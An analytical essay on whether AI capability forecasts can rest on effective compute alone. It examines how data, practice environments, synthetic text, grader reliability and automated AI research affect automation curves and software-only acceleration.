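The best defence of a single number is that developers keep compute, text and practice in roughly sensible proportions. Near those proportions, a simple approximation can be very accurate even if σ is low. With equal weights, the logarithm of capability is approximately the average of the logarithms of X and D. If D also grows in a steady relation to X, the logarithm of X alone is enough to predict capability.

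Suppose σ is 0.5 and effective compute is twice as large as data. The approximation then gives a capability of 1.41, which is 6% above the true value of 1.33. This error is trivial compared with the other uncertainties in a forecast of AI progress. But the approximation is 74% too high at a tenfold imbalance, and about five times the true value at a 100-fold imbalance.

Language models behave similarly. Videau and colleagues grouped the other team's runs by the ratio of tokens to parameters, fitted a curve from compute to loss within each group, and predicted the loss of the runs that used the most compute. Near the best ratio, the average error was 0.77%, slightly lower than the 0.88% from their own formula with both inputs. For models trained on too little text, the compute-only curves had an error of 1.32%, compared with 0.45% for the formula. Each compute-only curve was valid for only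 one ratio, so a developer couldn't use it to predict the effect of changing the ratio.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar case for capability as a whole. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, and their best guess is that the effect of better algorithms on capability is also roughly constant. However, text and practice grew along with compute, so the trend would look the same whatever the value of σ. They would like to see the relation re-estimated with models released after 2024.

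A single number is therefore a sensible tool for forecasting the next generation or two of models, provided developers keep expanding their data at the usual pace. If data for some kind of work grew only 100-fold while effective compute crossed Davidson's 10,000-fold gap, the approximation would put capability at 1,000, but the true figure at σ = 0.5 would be 198.

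## What happens to a single automation curve

In Davidson's framework, every cognitive task has one threshold of effective compute. The automation curve plots the share of tasks whose thresholds AI has passed at each level of effective compute.

If tasks have the same order of difficulty for every AI system, then of any two systems, one can do everything the other can. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of how AI could change the economy, uses a single order like this, numbering tasks from 0 to 1 by difficulty. When the automated share is 0.4, AI can do exactly the tasks numbered up to 0.4.

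### From a curve to a surface

Suppose capability depends on both X, effective compute without any benefit from practice, and V, the stock of practice tasks in environments. A boundary separates the combinations of X and V that are enough for a given task from those that aren't. The boundary slopes where compute can replace practice, but where it can't, there is a minimum V below which no amount of compute is enough.

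The share of tasks whose boundaries a developer has crossed has a value for every combination of X and V, so it forms a surface. A developer moves along a path on this surface as its inputs grow. A plot of the share against X alone shows only how the share changes along that path.

The surface reduces to a single curve in two cases. In the first, weak separability holds, meaning every task's boundary is a contour of the same index. In the second, V always grows in the same relation to X, so there is only one route.

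### Ten tasks and two routes

Suppose an economy has ten equally valuable tasks. Six depend only on effective compute (X), and AI can do them once X reaches 1, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 respectively. The other four depend on practice (V), and AI can do them once V reaches 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 respectively. Both inputs start at 1. On the balanced route, V grows as fast as X. On the compute-heavy route, V grows only tenfold for every hundredfold increase in X. All these numbers are invented.

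| Effective compute (X) | Practice (V), balanced | Tasks automated, balanced | Practice (V), compute-heavy | Tasks automated, compute-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 32 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 8 |

The balanced route goes from 20% to 100% over a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, the same gap as Davidson's best guess. The compute-heavy route reaches only 80% with the same effective compute. If the compute-heavy route continued, V would not reach 10,000 until X reached 100 million.

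Developers on the two routes also automate different tasks. The balanced developer at X = 1,000 and the compute-heavy developer at X = 10,000 can each automate eight tasks. But the compute-heavy developer can't do one of the practice tasks that the balanced developer can, and it can do an extra compute task instead, so no single ordering of the tasks by difficulty fits both.

The route matters only because X doesn't measure a developer's practice. Two developers with the same X and the same V can automate the same tasks, whichever route they took. If the compute-heavy developer stopped at X = 10,000 and bought practice tasks until V also reached 10,000, the share of tasks it can automate would rise from 80% to 100% with no increase in effective compute, which would be a vertical line on a chart of automation against effective compute.

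The example assumes that compute can't replace practice at all. Suppose instead that the four practice tasks depend on X^0.2 × V^0.8, with the same thresholds, so a developer can make up for 1% less practice with about 4% more compute. The balanced route stays the same. The compute-heavy route still reaches 80% at X = 10,000, but it now reaches 100% at about 4.6 million instead of 100 million. It still needs about 460 times as much effective compute as the balanced route to get to 100%.

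### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research may depend on different inputs from most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capability into a narrow kind, C₁, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad kind, C₂, which raises economic output. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour or training compute.

Their answer uses elasticities. The elasticity ε(Y, Z) is the percentage change in Y caused by a 1% increase in Z. If A is algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ is the amount it improves per unit of time, the growth rate of A rises as A rises when

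ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

The first term describes how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones, which may get easier or harder. The second is a feedback loop in which better algorithms raise narrow capability and narrow capability speeds up research. Broad capability doesn't appear in either term, so algorithms could improve faster and faster without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy.

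For broad capability to accelerate too, the condition is

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A > 1

The new term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, is the percentage change in ε(C₂, A) when A rises by 1%. It is negative if each improvement in algorithms adds proportionally less to broad capability than the one before. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2. With a superelasticity of −0.1, the total is 1.1 and both kinds of capability can accelerate. With −0.5, the total is 0.7, so algorithmic progress accelerates while the growth of broad capability slows.

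A shortage of practice could easily make the term that negative. In the equal-weight CES function with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, if data and training compute stay fixed while algorithms improve, the superelasticity is −0.5 when effective compute equals data and −0.91 when effective compute is ten times larger. It approaches −1 as effective compute grows further. Broad capability would then accelerate only if the first two terms added up to nearly 2.

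Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that AI could surpass people at optimising algorithms before it does in other practical areas, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Their best guess for capability as a whole is a superelasticity near zero, but they base it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't separate skill at optimising algorithms from skill in other areas.

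They also call the clean division a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and some of it could extend to other work. In the ten-task example, if AI research needed only the six compute tasks, the compute-heavy developer would have automated all of it at X = 10,000 but would still be unable to automate two other tasks.

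### What the forecasting models count

Davidson's model already has more than one curve. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists separate levels of automation for producing goods and services and for research and development. Research thresholds are slightly lower, so AI might automate 40% of research tasks by the time it can automate 20% of tasks in the economy. But the effective compute of the largest training run sets both levels, so one can't stall while the other advances. The model uses CES functions to describe how labour, capital and AI combine to produce output, but not how compute and data combine to produce capability.

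In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson suggests that a fuller framework might replace the gap in effective compute with a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or with better data and environments. He thinks that including data could make the transition slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can get more of it. He notes that the supply of high-quality data, unlike compute, was not already doubling every one to three years.

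His final estimates lengthen the model's transition by about 30%, partly to allow for work such as gathering data. This may make the dates more accurate, but it delays every task alike and so doesn't change their order.

Davidson's framework treats other differences between tasks as differences in compute. He estimates a compute gap of more than 100,000-fold if full automation requires training on problems that take a month of thought, while 20% automation needs only problems that take ten seconds. He also lets developers replace some training compute with inference compute, which he thinks could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller. Neither adjustment accounts for tasks that lack suitable practice.

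*GATE* reduces the relation to a short formula. Between the point where new automation begins and the point where it is complete, the share of tasks is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ)

Here f₀ is the share automated at the start, T is the effective compute needed to automate everything, and Δ is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute from the start to T. C combines the physical compute of the largest training run, better algorithms and the extra capability gained from inference compute. With f₀ = 20% and Δ = 4, the formula gives the table's balanced route of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

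Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues say that users could replace this formula with any other function of compute. The curve's shape would change, but the share would still depend on C alone, so the compute-heavy route would need a different curve. They acknowledge that *GATE* omits data availability and quality and treats algorithmic progress as one-dimensional, and they propose adding data in future work.

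The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts several milestones, including the full automation of coding and an AI system much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. It relates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete to effective training compute, and it treats research taste, the judgement needed to choose good experiments, as a separate stage. The model is more detailed than a single automation curve for all work, but most of the detail concerns AI research.

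METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, partly because the larger model is extremely sensitive to time horizon. The simpler model also forecasts the automation of AI research, which is a narrow capability in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. A forecaster who uses either model to date the automation of office work has to assume that progress in coding and research carries over.

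### A test of one curve for time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat METR's time horizon as a function of effective training compute alone:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier for better algorithms. One assumption is that compute spent on experiments drives improvements in A. Data has no term of its own, so any past gains from better data count as improvements in algorithms, and therefore as results of experimental compute.

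Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Under the paper's assumptions, this implies that F, the function relating effective compute to time horizon, is a power law, so a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. Two model families with different algorithms should then form parallel lines when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes.

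Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, using 30 estimates of time horizon. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting height but the same slope, and the shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. This rose to 94.9% when they accounted for all sizes of Llama model being trained on the same amount of text.

The result is good evidence that a curve can work within a model family, but much weaker evidence that one curve covers every way of investing, because the researchers chose families whose models differ little in methods or data quality. Separate starting heights also absorb any fixed advantage that a family's data gives it on a particular benchmark. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and the lines flatten somewhat at the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*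 estimated a much steeper slope for LLaMA 2 than for LLaMA 3.1, also from few models.

A forecast that leaves out data can underestimate the pace of AI progress as well as overestimate it. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, Whitfill and colleagues forecast a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, because slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If OpenAI responded by spending more on practice environments, time horizons could grow faster than they forecast.

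### Would the differences average out?

An economy has thousands of tasks, so errors in individual thresholds may cancel if they are independent. If each of 1,000 tasks had an independent 50% chance of being automated at a certain level of effective compute, the automated share would typically fall within about two percentage points of 50%. But a shortage of practice raises the requirements of many tasks at once, so those errors would not cancel. If the ten-task economy had 10,000 tasks in the same proportions, the compute-heavy route would still end 20 percentage points below the balanced one.

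A better defence is that developers rebalance their spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that minimises its research costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. By the same logic, if 1% more practice adds three times as much capability as 1% more compute, a developer should spend three times as much on practice as on compute. Developers would shift spending towards environments as these became the bottleneck, and those with similar aims would follow similar routes.

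Even perfect rebalancing wouldn't keep the inputs in a fixed ratio, because their prices change. If effective compute becomes 100 times cheaper while practice tasks cost the same, the best ratio of effective compute to practice rises tenfold in the equal-weight CES example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. A forecaster can still use one curve if prices follow a steady trend, but the curve will change when the trend does. It will also differ between a developer who wants to automate AI research and one who wants to sell office software. Outsiders can't easily check which route developers are taking, because very few estimates exist of what AI companies spend on data.

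The remaining defence of a single curve is that nobody knows the thresholds well enough for the choice of inputs to matter. Epoch AI itself warns that *GATE*'s numerical predictions are much less reliable than its general patterns. In the ten-task example, using the balanced curve for the compute-heavy developer at X = 10,000 overstates automation by 20 percentage points, as much as overstating effective compute tenfold would. A tenfold error is fairly small compared with the uncertainty in Davidson's estimate of the whole gap.

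This defence is much weaker for full automation, the endpoint of Davidson's forecast. The compute-heavy developer needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to get there as the balanced curve predicts. Widening the gap in the *GATE* formula from four tenfold increases to eight would correct the endpoint, but the formula would then predict 60% automation at X = 10,000, where the true figure is 80%. A curve with a different shape could fit both points, but only for a developer who stayed on the compute-heavy route.

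## Whether automated AI research can remove the data and environment limits

In the ten-task example, the compute-heavy developer fell behind because it couldn't use its compute to create practice for its models. Automated AI research might make that possible. AI systems that do research could use compute to write new training text, build practice environments and the programs that score them, and find methods that learn more from the same data. If this worked for every kind of task, a developer could use compute to get whatever data it lacked, and forecasters could go back to tracking effective compute alone.

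Even if automated AI research completely removed the data and environment limits, it would restore only part of the single-number view. Every task could be learned with some finite amount of compute. But developers would still have to divide their compute among different kinds of data, and the best split would depend on the skill. If a practice task in contract negotiation took 10,000 times as much compute to produce as one in coding, two developers with equal compute budgets could still produce models with very different abilities.

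### Rewriting existing text

The most common kind of synthetic text is a rewrite, in which a language model turns a web page into something like a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web pages. Models trained only on rewrites were no faster than those trained only on web pages.

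That saving leaves out the compute used to write the text. The web pages were also unfiltered, so part of the gain may have come from cleaning up bad ones. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include the cost of rewriting. If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens, a share R of which come from a rewriter with M parameters, the total compute is

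C = 6 × N × D + 4 × M × R × D

The rewriter needs about two operations per parameter to read each original token and two more to write each new token. If the rewriter and the new model both have N parameters, producing a rewritten token and training on it takes about 10N operations, compared with 6N for training on an original token.

One of their experiments comes close to testing whether compute can replace text. The team took 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a rewriter on a single pass through it, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best model trained on a mixture beat the best model trained on the original text alone. At the largest compute budget, equal to 24 passes through the original text, the best 3-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture that was 71% rewrites. By the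 cost formula, it trained on about 81 billion tokens but went through the original text fewer than five times.

Using compute to rewrite a fixed collection of text can therefore get more out of it than repeating it can. The team fine-tuned the rewriter on 1,000 documents that another model had rewritten, but that is too little text to add much outside knowledge. It is less clear how long the gains would continue. The scaling law that Roberts and colleagues fitted has a penalty for repeating the original text but none for repeatedly rewriting the same page, so it can't predict when rewriting will stop helping.

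Other work suggests that it does stop. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter, rewarding text that was clear, faithful to the source and useful to the new model at its current stage. Whenever the new model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriter and made another batch. For models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters and a tenth of the usual amount of text, this was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as simple repetition. But the process stopped producing gains after about three rounds, and it relied on outside models to write and judge the text. If demand for text doubles every year, a gain of that size would postpone a shortage by about two years. Roberts and colleagues report that *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) found that gains in mathematics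 levelled off at around 300 billion synthetic tokens.

How well rewrites replace original text also depends on the skill being measured. In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues had plenty of web text and used rewrites from SmolLM2, a small existing model. For predicting general web text, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose with the compute budget and reached 32% at 10²² FLOP. For mathematics and code, it reached 100% at much smaller budgets. SmolLM2 had trained on better mathematics and code than the web collection contained, so much of this gain probably came from data it had already seen. If so, the rewriting transferred data from one model to another and created little new data.

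### Whether models get worse when trained on model output

Model collapse is the idea that models trained on the output of earlier models get worse, because each generation loses some of the variety of the original text. According to Kang and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues formalised the idea in 2023, and Dohmatob and colleagues later argued that collapse could happen even if only 1% of the training data was synthetic. The evidence for that claim came from simplified mathematical models and an experiment with a 124-million-parameter language model.

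Kang and colleagues found support for both sides. They saw no deterioration when they mixed rewrites with web pages. They also generated textbooks, starting from a topic instead of a source page. Models trained only on textbooks, or on two-thirds textbooks, had a notably higher loss than models trained on web pages. With one-third textbooks, models reached a lower loss than those trained on web pages after about 20 billion tokens. The team's fitted curves imply that, with unlimited data and model size, almost every mixture would reach a lower loss than web pages alone, which is the opposite of what the strongest version of the collapse argument predicts.

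A model can also outperform the one that wrote part of its training text. The largest model that Roberts and colleagues trained had 22 billion parameters, and 32% of its training text was rewrites by SmolLM2. It predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2 did, with about a tenth of the training compute.

However, these experiments cover one generation of synthetic text, or a few rounds that always started from human-written pages. Automated research could involve many generations. So far, the evidence shows that synthetic text can extend a human collection, not that it can replace one. More capable models also don't necessarily write better training text. When Kang and colleagues compared models for rewriting text, one with 8 billion parameters produced better data than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse.

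### Practice tasks that AI systems write

Some practice tasks come with a way to check the answers. A developer can automatically delete one function from working software and train a model to rewrite it, using the software's existing tests as the grader. An AI model can also write the environment, as in the experiment by Szot and colleagues. In that experiment, variety became more important than quantity as the number of tasks grew.

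Cunningham and colleagues are fairly optimistic that automated AI research can ease these limits. They think filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, whereas the production of post-training data may be easier to scale with investment and to automate. Developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments, and AI systems could help design them.

The weak point is the grader. Suppose a grader passes every correct attempt but also 5% of wrong ones. The table uses invented numbers to show what share of the passing attempts are correct.

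| Attempts that are really correct | Passing attempts that are really correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 2% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A grader that works well for easy tasks can therefore teach a model mostly wrong answers on hard ones. Extra compute allows more attempts, but the share of false passes stays the same. A grader that passed only 0.1% of wrong attempts would raise the 29% in the third row to 95%.

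AI systems could find many grading errors when they can check answers independently, such as by running the code or verifying a proof. If the only check is another model's rating, that model may make the same mistakes as the one it scores.

### When only people or the world can judge

Compute can't make real outcomes arrive sooner. Suppose a model needs ten rounds of practice to learn to negotiate contracts, and the results of each round take six months to appear. Training then takes five years, even if the developer runs a million negotiations at once. A simulation would be faster, but the developer would need real outcomes to check its accuracy.

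Cunningham and colleagues describe a way that fields where success is hard to check might catch up with software and mathematics. More capable AI would increase economic output, which would pay for collecting more data. The supply of data would then depend on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on how much compute developers have.

AI systems that are good only at optimising algorithms might also discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such a method would multiply the value of scarce data, which can raise capability far more than an equal gain in effective compute.

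### How much research AI systems can do

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that many past improvements in pretraining data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. They could train models on several versions of a dataset and keep the version that works best. In small public experiments, better data has saved more compute than better methods, so automating the search for better data could speed up an important source of progress.

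Small trials can mislead, though. The best filter for web text becomes looser as compute grows, so an automated researcher that tested filters only in small runs would choose one too strict for a large run. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale.

AI companies say that using their own systems in research brings large benefits, but these figures are self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but consider that estimate very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also reports that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models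 of 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures use of compute, and the benefit could have grown much less.

In an experiment by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues also describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The result for AI agents came from a single run on one problem, so it is weak evidence about research in general.

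### Whether more researchers can make up for limited compute

Even if AI systems could do all the work of human researchers, they would still need compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* examines what would happen if the total amount of compute stayed fixed. Better algorithms would let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the algorithms further. In the model, the speed of improvement is proportional to

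A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of existing algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. F is a CES function that combines compute and labour into research effort. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

If the elasticity of substitution σ is above 1, explosive growth in algorithmic quality requires φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute caps research effort, and explosive growth requires φ alone to be above 1. They find such a high φ fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause explosive growth.

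Both estimates of σ use 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first, the companies used much more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages, which gives a σ of 2.58. The second replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, and the resulting σ is −0.10, which is effectively zero. With equal weights on both inputs, increasing only the number of researchers 100-fold would multiply research effort by about 35 if σ were 2.58, and would not increase it if σ were zero.

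The data can't settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments, which is crucial to the second estimate, therefore never changes in their data. They also used total headcount, which includes staff who do no research. Even the first estimate is fragile. When they calculated compute prices another way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold under which compute becomes a bottleneck.

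### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to keep accelerating without more people or training compute. They multiply three quantities, and the result has to be above 1:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which makes this 1.
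2. The second quantity is how much research productivity rises for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
3. The third is how many ECI points a developer gains when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1. They put this at 6.5.

The second quantity therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. To estimate its value, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no measurable help at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

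The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true average below 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so the recent gain may be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold improvement had come during the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast software improves. The table applies the same formula to several published rates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

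| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach's team, small training runs) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach's team, frontier runs) | 18% |
| 3-fold (the rate in the calibration) | 15% |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess for all of training) | 7% |

The 9% estimate would already be above the threshold at Ho's rate, but far below it at the rate for small runs. Research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold since AI agents began doing some of the work, which would raise every figure in the table.

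The calibration also relies on effective compute being a good measure of capability. The 6.5 points come from models that had more data as well as more compute. If data stopped growing while algorithms improved, each improvement would probably add fewer points, and AI would have to help researchers more to keep progress accelerating.

### Scale dependence and better environments

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho corrects earlier estimates of whether automated research would lead to a software-only acceleration in two ways. Those estimates assumed that software progress was about threefold a year, and using his best guess of tenfold instead makes an acceleration look more likely. But the estimates also attributed to researchers the gains that came from using the same methods in larger training runs. If training compute stopped growing, those gains would stop too, however many AI researchers a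 developer had.

Ho can imagine automated researchers getting around this limit, either by finding methods with a much steeper slope or by finding many improvements that work equally well at every scale. He suspects both are hard, since otherwise people would already have found such methods. He thinks a software-only acceleration is less likely than he did before studying the question, but he still gives about a 15% chance to software progress of 100,000-fold in a year.

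Forethought is less sure whether scale dependence would help or hinder an acceleration. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm worth using, past progress at a fixed scale may be a poor guide to future progress. If an acceleration began when developers could train with 10³² FLOP, there might be many useful algorithms to find that make no difference at 10²⁷ FLOP.

Better data could also weaken the compute limit. Ho suggests that building better RL environments might accelerate progress, although he doesn't know how far this could go. The value of better data may also depend on scale, and training on new environments takes compute. AI systems can build environments most easily where a program can check the answers, so this acceleration would probably be fastest in coding, mathematics and parts of AI research, and would do less for work such as contract negotiation.
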